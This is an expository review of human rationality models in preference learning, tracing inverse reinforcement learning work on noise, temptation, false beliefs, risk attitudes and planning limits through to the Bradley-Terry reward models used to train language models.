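# Models of human rationality in preference learning, from inverse reinforcement learning to language-model reward models

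## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from what they do and choose. Engineers use it when they cannot write a goal down directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is not clear how to express that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a crude formula often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, pose the same problem because there is no formula for a helpful answer either.

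In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get a high score. A reward function assigns that score, giving each outcome or output a number that represents how much a person wants it. A policy is the rule the system uses to act, such as a robot's rule for turning sensor readings into movements or a chatbot's rule for turning questions into replies. Usually a programmer supplies the reward function, and training finds a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with a person's observed behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. The person is called the demonstrator, and the record of what they did is called a demonstration.

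Many tasks are easy to judge but hard to demonstrate. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues therefore had human raters watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better clip. They used these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which output raters prefer, and trained the robot to score well on it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers later applied it to language models by having raters compare written answers.

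*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the rater sees both options, whereas a person giving a demonstration chooses from every course of action they could have taken, and nobody lists these. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, because the person could have left it running.

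A choice carries no information about a want until some assumption connects the two. That assumption is the rationality model: the rule by which a person's reward function produces their choices, including their mistakes. In the language of probability, a system that observes a choice $c$ updates its opinion of each candidate reward function $r$ by

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\,P(r).$$

The last term is the probability the system assigned to reward function $r$ before observing the choice. The middle term is the rationality model, which gives the probability that someone with reward function $r$ would make this choice. A different rationality model can lead to a different conclusion from the same behavior.

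### The smoker who wishes to quit

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. If the rationality model assumes that people do what they most want, apart from random slips, then hundreds of days of smoking are overwhelming evidence that this person prefers smoking to not smoking. If the model allows for temptation, for instance through hyperbolic discounting, which gives immediate rewards disproportionate weight relative to later ones, then the same record is compatible with a person who, all told, would much rather have quit. A third model might allow the smoker to be wrong about what cigarettes do to the body, in which case the smoking is little evidence of how much they care about their health.

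All three models predict that the smoker will smoke tomorrow, so checking predictions against behavior cannot distinguish between them. Evans and colleagues also conclude that a model can predict well and still miss what the person values. The difference matters when a system acts on what it infers. An assistant built on the first model would keep the smoker supplied with cigarettes, while one built on the second would help the smoker get rid of them.

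A skeptic's claim that a smoker really prefers to smoke, and doesn't mean it when they say they want to quit, assumes a rationality model in which regret carries no information about preferences. Economists have a respectable tradition of inferring preferences from choices in this way, called revealed preference. But observing more days of smoking does not support this model over its rivals.

Evans and colleagues also built a small example in which allowing for temptation reverses the inferred preference. A simulated person makes three trips for food, ending twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian cafe. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 points) also thought the person preferred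 the cafe. Both figures are close to 50%, so they only weakly support a preference for the cafe. They are better evidence that a reasonable observer can think someone values one option most despite choosing another more often.

### The Boltzmann rule

Most of the field uses a much simpler rationality model than that. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, the earliest IRL work assumed that demonstrators act optimally, and then several groups with different motivations converged on the same relaxation of that assumption. It goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

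$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q(b))}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, meaning its immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterward. When the options are finished items, such as two written answers, no later reward follows, so $Q$ is just the reward $r$. The rationality coefficient is $\beta$. When $\beta = 0$, every option is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large, the person picks the best option almost every time. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference.

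One derivation of the exponential form, set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), supposes that a person perceives each option's value with a random error and chooses whichever looks best. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the exponential form. Jeon and colleagues instead suppose that a person settles for "good enough", landing on average within a fixed distance of the best available reward. They derive the exponential form as the distribution over choices that assumes the least beyond that. The form is also used because it has a simple gradient, which makes it convenient for training neural networks, but none of these reasons is based on observing how people choose.

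With two options, worth $r_1$ and $r_0$, the rule shrinks to something very compact. The chance of picking the first is

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1} + e^{\beta r_0}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{\beta r_1}$ gives

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_0)}} = \sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_0)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

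When two outputs differ in reward by 1, the rater picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 0$, the rater picks the better one 50% of the time, however large the gap.

### How β disappears

Now suppose that we see only the answers, and a rater picks one output over another 88% of the time. This fits a rater with $\beta = 2$ and a reward gap of 1, but also one with $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 2. In general, if we multiply every reward by $\beta$ and call the result $r'$, then $\sigma(r'_1 - r'_0)$ gives exactly the same probability for every pair. Comparisons therefore determine only the product of $\beta$ and reward, however many we collect. They also don't fix the zero point, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the differences unchanged. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to have an average of zero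 partly for that reason.

To measure $\beta$ separately, a researcher needs people to answer according to a reward function the researcher already knows. Ghosal and colleagues asked for feedback five times for each of four known reward functions and fitted $\beta$ to the answers. This works in a grid of colored squares, where the researcher can tell participants which colors to favor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* judges the method infeasible for most tasks, and it is hard to see what the known reward would be for essay quality.

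So language-model work omits $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) derives what he calls the canonical reward model and arrives at $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, with no rationality coefficient. Ghosal and colleagues trace this practice back at least to the 2017 robotics work, which also omitted $\beta$.

If a single $\beta$ describes every comparison, this does not change the ranking of outputs, because the learned scores are the true scores multiplied by a positive constant.

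Assuming a fixed $\beta$ causes problems when the true $\beta$ varies. Suppose half the answers come from careful raters with $\beta = 2$ and half from hurried ones with $\beta = 0.5$. For a true gap of 1, the two groups pick the better output 88% and 62% of the time, or 75% together, from which a model with $\beta = 1$ infers a gap of about 1.1. For a true gap of 3, the pooled figure is 91%, and the model infers a gap of about 2.3. A gap three times as large is therefore estimated as only about twice as large, and rescaling every gap by the same factor cannot correct this. $\beta$ can also vary by question, because some comparisons are harder than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed $\beta$ as the standard approach, and proposes letting it vary from one comparison to the next.

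The coefficient also matters whenever something else fixes the scale of reward. In the grid experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, the system chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions, so it could not freely rescale them to compensate for a wrong $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ too high did more damage than setting it too low, because a system that overestimates people's reliability treats their mistakes as strong evidence of what they want.

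### Four ways to choose badly

The Boltzmann rule describes only one of the several kinds of error people make. It describes random noise, which has no fixed direction and causes fewer errors as the difference in value between the options grows. For example, a shopper torn between two similar jams sometimes buys the one she likes slightly less, but hardly ever buys one she hates. A lapse is a random answer whose probability stays the same however large the difference, as when the phone distracts someone filling in a survey and they tick a box without reading it. A systematic bias pushes choices in a consistent direction, so it does not average out over many choices. A diner's habit of ordering the first item on the menu is one example. A false belief is a mistake about the situation, and the choice may be sensible given that mistake, as when a man sets out for a noodle shop because he does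 not know it has closed.

$\beta$ measures noise, but lapses require a small change to the model. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, so the predicted probability of choosing the better option never rises above 95%. Under the plain logistic formula, a rater facing a reward gap of 10 should pick the worse output about once in 22,000 comparisons, so one stray click pushes the fitted gap strongly downward. With the lapse rate included, the same click is a 1-in-20 event and has little effect on the fitted gap.

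The formula has no term for bias or false belief. In the noodle-shop case, also from Evans and colleagues, the man ends up eating at the vegetarian cafe farther along the road. A model that assumes he has full knowledge can explain the trip only as a preference for the cafe or as noise. To infer that he wanted noodles, it would need a belief model, an explicit account of what he thinks is true. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudging of high and low probabilities as departures from optimal choice that noisy rationality does not account for.

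Choosing $\beta$ well can partly compensate for a bias. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting $\beta$ to people's actual behavior improved the inferred rewards even when those people had systematic biases. With a lower $\beta$, the system treats each choice as weaker evidence of preference, which limits the error a bias can cause. But for any positive $\beta$, $\sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_0))$ exceeds one half exactly when $r_1$ exceeds $r_0$, so the system always infers that a person prefers whichever option they choose more often than not.

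If the smoker accepts 95% of the cigarettes they are offered, the Boltzmann rule at $\beta = 1$ implies a reward gap of about 2.9 in favor of smoking. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 doubles the gap, and no positive $\beta$ changes its sign. But suppose a craving adds 4 in favor of smoking when the smoker chooses, without changing what they want. Then, still at $\beta = 1$, the same 95% implies a reward gap of about −1.1, meaning the smoker would rather not smoke. The size of this craving is invented, and the smoker's choices would fit any other size equally well. Determining it requires other evidence, such as what the smoker says about quitting, or an assumption about how temptation works.

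IRL and robotics researchers worked on such assumptions for years. Christiano, first author on the 2017 comparison work, urged in an essay on goal inference that IRL research aimed at controlling AI pay particular attention to modeling mistakes. Yet the reward models now used to train chatbots descend from the comparison formula, with logistic noise and little else. Lambert remarks that reward modeling and IRL share a high-level problem statement, although people often treat them as totally separate fields. This leaves three questions: why the richer rationality models disappeared as preference learning moved to language models, what harm their absence does when raters repeatedly err in the same direction, and whether the proposals made since 2024 have brought them back or only something similar.

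## Models of short-sighted, misinformed and risk-sensitive demonstrators, 2000–2020

Ng and Russell formalized IRL in 2000 without discussing how the demonstrator arrives at their behavior. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) points out that this amounts to assuming the demonstrator chooses optimally. Under that assumption, a reward function that makes an observed action second best has probability zero, so a single mistake rules out the reward function that describes what the person really wants.

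Two later frameworks, Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) and maximum-entropy IRL (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008), replaced perfect choice with noisy choice. In a noisy model, a demonstrator's mistake makes the true reward function only somewhat less probable. Cundy and Filan prefer the Bayesian framework partly because it makes more realistic accounts of human behavior easy to include. A researcher can replace the planner, which is the rationality model written as a function from rewards to behavior, without changing the rest of the Bayesian update.

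*Human irrationality* sorts the possible replacements by where they enter one equation. An optimal planner works out the value $V(s)$ of being in state $s$ by applying this update until the values settle:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,].$$

The sum averages over the states $s'$ that action $a$ might lead to, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Replacing the maximum with a softer choice gives Boltzmann rationality. Changing $P$ models a person with false beliefs about what their actions do. For example, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one turns an 80% chance of success into 94%, which describes someone who overestimates their control over events. Changing $r$ can model someone who especially dislikes losses. Applying the update only $h$ times models someone who looks $h$ steps ahead and ignores everything beyond.

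*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates short-sightedness with a grid-world planner that walks straight to a small reward nearby and never considers the large one farther off. Shah and colleagues credit Evans and Goodman's 2015 work and the 2016 paper on smokers and donut shops with IRL methods that account for myopia and hyperbolic discounting.

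### Discounting and temptation

Hyperbolic discounting shrinks the value of an outcome as its delay grows, steeply at first and then more gently. In the simplest version, a delay of $d$ days multiplies the value by $1/(1+d)$. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, a person who discounts this way compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the money today. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they compare 100/31 ≈ 3.2 with 110/32 ≈ 3.4 and decide to wait. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, which reduces value by the same percentage for each day of delay, never causes this reversal, because the ratio between the discounted values of the two offers stays the same.

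Evans and colleagues built a planner for such a person. The value they place on taking action $a$ in state $s$, when that moment lies $d$ steps in the future, is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

$U(s,a)$ is the undiscounted reward for the action itself, and $k$ sets the strength of the discounting, with no discounting when $k=0$. The second term adds up everything that follows, given the next state $s'$ and the action $a'$ the person expects to take there. When the person acts, $d=0$, and they choose by the Boltzmann rule, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,0}[a])$.

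The recursion still requires an assumption about how the agent predicts $a'$. A naive agent wrongly expects their future self to weigh things as they do now, so they predict $a'$ using a delay of $d+1$. A sophisticated agent correctly expects their future self to discount from that later moment, so they predict $a'$ using a delay of 0.

The paper illustrates this with two walkers, Alice and Beth, who have similar tastes. A donut chain has a branch near their starting point and another on the short road to a vegetarian cafe. To see how the planner works with some invented numbers, suppose $k=1$, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 27. The nearby branch is 4 steps from the start, the roadside branch 5 steps, and the cafe 9 steps by the short road or 11 by a detour that avoids the donuts.

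Alice is naive. At the start the nearby branch is worth 10/5 = 2 to her and the cafe 27/10 = 2.7, so she sets out for the cafe. Four steps later she is one step from the roadside branch and five from the cafe. The donut is now worth 10/2 = 5 and the cafe 27/6 = 4.5, so she buys the donut. Her route makes no sense as a plan for either meal, since a person who wanted donuts from the start would have gone to the nearby branch.

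Beth is sophisticated, so she predicts this. She expects the short road to end at a donut, which is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 from where she stands. The nearby branch is worth 2 and the detour to the cafe is worth 27/12 = 2.25, so she takes the detour.

### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

Suppose we see only the walks. If we ignore noise and hold $k$ and the value of a donut fixed, we can infer from Alice's route that the cafe is worth between 20 and 30 to her. If it were worth less than 20, she would have gone straight to the nearby branch, and if it were worth more than 30, she would have resisted the roadside one. Beth's detour implies a value between 24 and 30, because above 30 she could have trusted herself to pass the roadside branch on the short road. A different $k$ would change these limits, so each walk constrains the reward and the discounting jointly.

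Evans and colleagues made this inference over five unknowns at once: the rewards $U$, the person's beliefs $p(s)$, the discount strength $k$, the noise level $\beta$, and the type $Y$, which records whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. Writing $\theta$ for the whole bundle and $a_{0:T}$ for the observed actions,

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

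They gave each unknown a uniform prior over a bounded range, divided the continuous ranges into a grid, and computed the result exactly by going through every combination of values.

The belief distribution $p(s)$ gives the probability the person assigns to each possible state of the world, such as whether a noodle shop is open. After an observation $o$, the person updates to $p(s \mid o) \propto p(s)\,p(o \mid s)$, and they plan by averaging over the states they consider possible. The trip toward the closed noodle shop follows the same route as Beth's detour, so an observer who doesn't know the person's beliefs cannot tell whether the walk was an escape from temptation, a mistake about opening hours or a series of random steps. The inference therefore divides probability among all three explanations.

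The route also explains why the model assigned a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to a cafe preference after three trips, even though two of them ended in donuts. A model that used only where the person ate would favor a donut preference. If people choose the place they prefer 73% of the time, two donut meals and one cafe meal favor a donut preference by 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73. But the cafe trip was Beth's detour, and a donut lover has little reason to take a longer route to a vegetarian cafe, whereas temptation can explain why a cafe lover would eat donuts. The probability of a cafe preference rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise, as expected if noise is the main rival explanation.

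The model compares undiscounted rewards, so by construction it treats the patient planner's preferences as the correct ones. One might object that the person at the donut counter knows what they want just as well as the person planning the walk. Favoring the planner is defensible for a smoker who regrets each cigarette, but more doubtful for somebody who simply enjoys donuts.

### What human judges made of the same walks

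No real person took these walks, so there was no true preference to check the model's inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's inferences with people's, reasoning that people have a lifetime of practice at guessing what others want.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the cafe best. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above a wish for variety or a simple liking for donuts or long walks. Since the earlier trips had already pointed to the cafe, the experiment tested how people explain a lapse from a known preference, not whether they could infer the preference.

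In the second experiment, the judges, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, didn't have that help. They knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations. Mistaken beliefs and plain preferences came up more often than temptation. A typical explanation of Alice's walk was that she didn't know about the nearer donut store. The model and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk. The model gave temptation a low score because temptation produces these routes only within a narrow range of rewards, as the limits of 20 and 30 above suggest.

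In the third experiment, 54% of judges inferred a cafe preference from the three trips. The paper's 95% interval of ±7 points looks too narrow. For 50 independent yes-or-no answers, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval of about ±14. This makes the slim majority even weaker evidence, so the first two experiments better support the claim that people reason about temptation and false belief when they interpret behavior. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to use a standard other than human judgment, which is sensible because the judges and the model could be wrong in the same way.

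### Wrong beliefs about how things work

People can be wrong about facts, such as whether a noodle shop is open, and also about what their own actions do, as when a driver skids on an icy road. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model a person who plans nearly optimally but misunderstands the effects of her actions. If a user presses a "left" button to move a cursor left, but the button actually moves it down, an IRL method that assumes she understands the controls infers that she wants to go down.

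Their planner is a version of the noisy one, with

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\,[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

and actions chosen with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. The dynamics $T$ give the probability of each next state. Earlier methods set $T$ to the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues let it stand for what the person believes, and estimate it from behavior.

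To do this they need tasks whose reward function $R$ they already know. They search for a single $T$, shared across the tasks, that makes the observed actions as probable as possible, while a penalty keeps each task's $Q$ consistent with the equation above. They can then use the inferred beliefs to infer what the person wants on a new task. One training task is not enough, because if the only task is to reach a particular flag, the belief that every button leads to the flag explains any behavior perfectly. Using several flags in different places rules that belief out.

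In a simulation on a 7-by-7 grid, Reddy and colleagues scrambled a simulated user's four direction buttons. Standard IRL failed to learn the user's rewards, but IRL given the beliefs their method had learned recovered the rewards accurately. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together, without known tasks, beat random guessing but did much worse than theirs. In another simulation, the user steered a sliding object as though inertia did not exist, and the method recovered that belief.

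In the user study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. They crashed often. The beliefs fitted to their play described a game running more slowly than the real one, in which their timing would have been closer to right. To help the players, Reddy and colleagues used software that inferred from these beliefs where the player expected the craft to go at each moment, then fired whichever thruster would take it there under the real physics. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that their intended actions had been carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

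That is good evidence that the fitted beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them, because slow reflexes could also make someone play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest a similar possibility, that a person may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version to save effort. The study tested assistance rather than reward recovery, so the claim about recovering rewards from misguided behavior rests on the simulations.

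### Attitudes to risk

A person may understand the controls perfectly and still not know what will happen next. Most IRL assumes that people facing such uncertainty maximize their expected reward. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* and tested the resulting method on a driving game with ten participants.

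Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes, is one way to describe caution. In the notation of the follow-up paper by Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Suppose that following a car closely costs nothing unless the car ahead brakes hard, which happens 2.5% of the time and costs 100, while hanging back always costs 5. The expected cost of following closely is 2.5, so a risk-neutral driver stays close. A driver who considers only the worst 5% of cases hangs back, because half of those cases are hard stops and following closely therefore costs 50 on average. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost.

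Majumdar and colleagues worked with a broader family, the coherent risk measures, of which this is one member. Every measure in the family has the form

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z],$$

where $Z$ is the uncertain cost and $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. The person behaves as if the worst distribution in the set were the true one. If the set contains only the real probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, they plan for the worst case.

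The envelope can also represent people's dislike of unknown odds. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the known urn whether red or black pays $10. No single estimate of the unknown mix can justify both choices, but an envelope from 40% to 60% red can, because the worst case for either bet on the unknown urn is a 40% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the known urn.

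In the driving game, each participant had to follow an "erratic driver" closely without overtaking. The erratic driver picked one of five maneuvers every two seconds. Majumdar and colleagues used timing to separate what participants wanted from how cautious they were. Once the erratic driver has begun a maneuver, the participant faces no uncertainty until the next one, so their reaction shows which costs they care about. Their behavior just before the next maneuver shows how they prepare for uncertainty. The fitting starts with an envelope of all distributions over the five maneuvers, and each observed action rules out some of them. For example, a participant who stays close just before the next maneuver cannot be giving much weight to a hard stop.

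Trained on one minute of driving and tested on another, the risk-sensitive model predicted better than the risk-neutral one for eight of the ten participants, by about 30% in the best cases. Some of these improvements were tiny, and for one participant the error rose from 5.6 to 11.6. The reported errors average 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one across all ten participants, or 5.2 and 6.0 without that participant. That participant's high error came from an envelope that still covered almost every distribution, which Majumdar and colleagues suspect was due to too little data. Because the method only removes distributions from the envelope, it also cannot recover when a driver's attitude to risk changes partway through.

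Singh and colleagues extended the planner to span several maneuvers and replaced the joystick with a steering wheel and pedals. They again tested ten people and report that their model predicted behavior more accurately than the risk-neutral model, especially where a collision was possible. In parallel, Ratliff and Mazumdar used gradient descent to fit models from behavioral economics in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They tested the models on a grid world and on a simulation of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's prices and travel times.

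### Prospect theory

The best-known of those economic models is prospect theory, from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. It holds that people distort both the size of gains and losses and the probabilities attached to them. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, put its later form, cumulative prospect theory, into a robot's model of its human partner. The perceived value of a reward $R$ is

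$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ -\ell\,(-R)^{b} & \text{if } R < 0, \end{cases}$$

with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, so that the difference between $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $1,010 and $1,020. When $\ell$ exceeds 1, losses weigh more than gains. For gains, the perceived weight of a probability $p$ is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}},$$

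and losses have the same formula with an exponent of their own. With more than two outcomes, the theory applies this curve to cumulative probabilities.

People offered a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130 tend to take the sure $100, even though the gamble has a higher expected value, $104. With $a = 0.88$ and $c = 0.61$, the 80% chance gets a weight of about 0.61. The gamble is then worth about 44 and the sure $100 about 58, so the model predicts the choice people tend to make. The same weighting curve gives a 5% chance a weight of about 0.13.

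Kwon and colleagues use these distorted values in the Boltzmann rule in place of expected reward. The plain Boltzmann rule always favors the option with the higher expected reward, so it can assign at most a 50% probability to the sure $100, even for a person who reliably takes it.

In an online study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The chance of the light turning red was 95% or 5%, and participants had either 8 seconds or unlimited time to decide. Some questions gave no odds, some stated them, and some gave past outcomes, such as the light turning red for 19 of the last 380 cars. Most people stopped in every condition, even when the risk was 5% and accelerating had the higher expected reward. A model based on prospect theory predicted these choices more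 accurately than a noisily rational one.

A participant might also have stopped because running a red light is dangerous or because they consider it wrong, and the payoffs include neither reason. The prospect-theory model would then be treating a missing part of the reward as a bias. The study took the rewards as given and fitted only the distortions, so it supports using the theory to predict people's choices more than to learn what they want. Prediction may be enough for a robot that shares a workspace with a person. In a second experiment, a robot arm stacked cups alongside a person, and the arm got in the way less when it used a model that predicted cautious choices. The pairs also finished more efficiently, and people preferred working with that version of the robot.

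### Planning in chunks

Cundy and Filan looked at a different limitation, that people choose from a few familiar methods and may overlook others. Someone crossing a city might consider walking or taking a taxi but never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. If they take a taxi, an observer who assumes they considered every option could conclude that they enjoy riding in taxis.

In Cundy and Filan's planner, the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule among options, meaning ready-made routines such as "drive to work" as well as single steps. The observer sees the steps but not the routines behind them. To score a reward function, the method therefore adds up every sequence of options that could have produced the observed path:

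$$P(\text{path} \mid r) = \sum_i P(\text{path} \mid \text{options}_i)\,P(\text{options}_i \mid r).$$

In a simulated 5-by-5 town, a taxi driver used familiar routes that were good but not the best. After five trips, the method gave the driver's true reward function a probability of 0.55, even without knowing in advance which routes the driver had learned. Standard Bayesian IRL gave it less than 0.03. The simulated driver used the same planner that the method assumed, so this result is close to a best case.

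The results with real people were less dramatic. In Wikispeedia, players click from one Wikipedia article to another, trying to reach a target page in as few links as possible. Cundy and Filan used a player's first clicks to predict which of two equally distant pages was the target. A set of about 150 routines for reaching popular pages, such as "United States" or "Europe", fitted the games best and raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. This roughly matched an older method based on the similarity of the articles' text, but fell short of the best method, which relied on hand-built features. Still, none of the other studies had evidence like this, from thousands of games played by people who did not know that anyone would model their planning.

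### Small worlds and a planner in the loop

To score a candidate reward function, these methods must predict what the person would do if they had it, which usually requires solving a planning problem. They must repeat this for every candidate, and each bias they allow for multiplies the work. Ten candidate values for each of five unknowns give 100,000 combinations, each requiring its own plan. Singh and colleagues describe repeated planning as a standard difficulty of maximum-entropy IRL, and a demanding one in large domains.

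Modeling demonstrators as hierarchical planners adds even more possibilities to consider. A routine that assigns one of four directions to each of 25 cells can take $4^{25}$ forms, about a million billion, and there are more possible sets of routines that a driver might know. Cundy and Filan allowed at most three routines, each leading to one of 16 destinations, which leaves 697 possible sets. They warn that, in general, the computation their method requires grows exponentially with the number of states.

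The other groups limited the computation needed for planning in different ways. Majumdar and colleagues assumed that drivers look only one maneuver ahead. Kwon and colleagues modeled drivers making a single decision with a few possible outcomes. Reddy and colleagues avoided solving each planning problem exactly, but they described beliefs about continuous tasks with at most seven numbers. They also assumed that the real dynamics were known or learned separately. The driving model likewise assumed that participants knew how the cars moved and which maneuvers were possible.

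The methods also needed a way to distinguish biases from preferences because, as Shah and colleagues recount, behavior alone cannot determine the reward function without assumptions about the planner. Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals, and Kwon and colleagues used stated payoffs. Majumdar and colleagues used the moments after each maneuver, when risk played no part. Evans and colleagues relied on a small family of planners and a prior over its members. In 2016 they listed more realistic domains as a priority for further work. Two years later, Cundy and Filan still called the obstacles to practical use "daunting problems".

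## What happens when the model of the human is wrong or unknown, 2017–2024

The planners built between 2000 and 2020 each allow for only a few kinds of human error, and may omit the one that explains a person's behavior. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because of the planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long work will take. An observer who allows only for hyperbolic discounting has to explain the student's late nights some other way, and may conclude that the student enjoys them. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

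Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavior is enough to reveal people's biases if we assume nothing about them beforehand.

### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. The planner turns $R$ into a policy $\pi$, which gives the person's action in every situation. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. The observer can therefore predict everything the person will do and learns nothing from watching further. The observer must still split $\pi$ into a planner and a reward function, and any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ is a candidate.

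Their theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ produces $\pi$ from $R$. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$. Christiano had argued much the same in his 2015 essay on goal inference.

Suppose that someone accepts every cigarette they are offered. The only two actions are accepting and declining, and at least four explanations fit.

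| Explanation | Reward for accepting | Reward for declining | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | Always accepts, whatever the rewards |
| Perfect rationality | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Perfect perversity | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Temptation | −1 | 0 | Adds 4 to accepting, then takes the higher |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs for indifference, perfect rationality and perfect perversity degenerate, and such pairs can be built for any policy. The fourth explanation, temptation, is the craving from the earlier smoking example. All four predict the same behavior, but an assistant would buy cigarettes under one explanation and hide them under another, and indifference would give it no basis for choosing.

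IRL researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is the scale of the rewards, which does no harm. The other arises when a person never faces a situation that would distinguish two reward functions, and observing the person in more environments helps to resolve it. This does not help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can do so in every environment.

Regret is the reward that a policy gives up compared with the best policy. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. In the cigarette example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from supplying a cigarette worth −1 when withholding it was worth 1. An assistant that tosses a coin to decide cuts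 its worst-case regret to 1, and no other policy does better.

### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, usually overcomes results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, its Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, degenerate explanations, such as a planner that ignores rewards, are among the simplest available, so Occam's razor does not rule them out.

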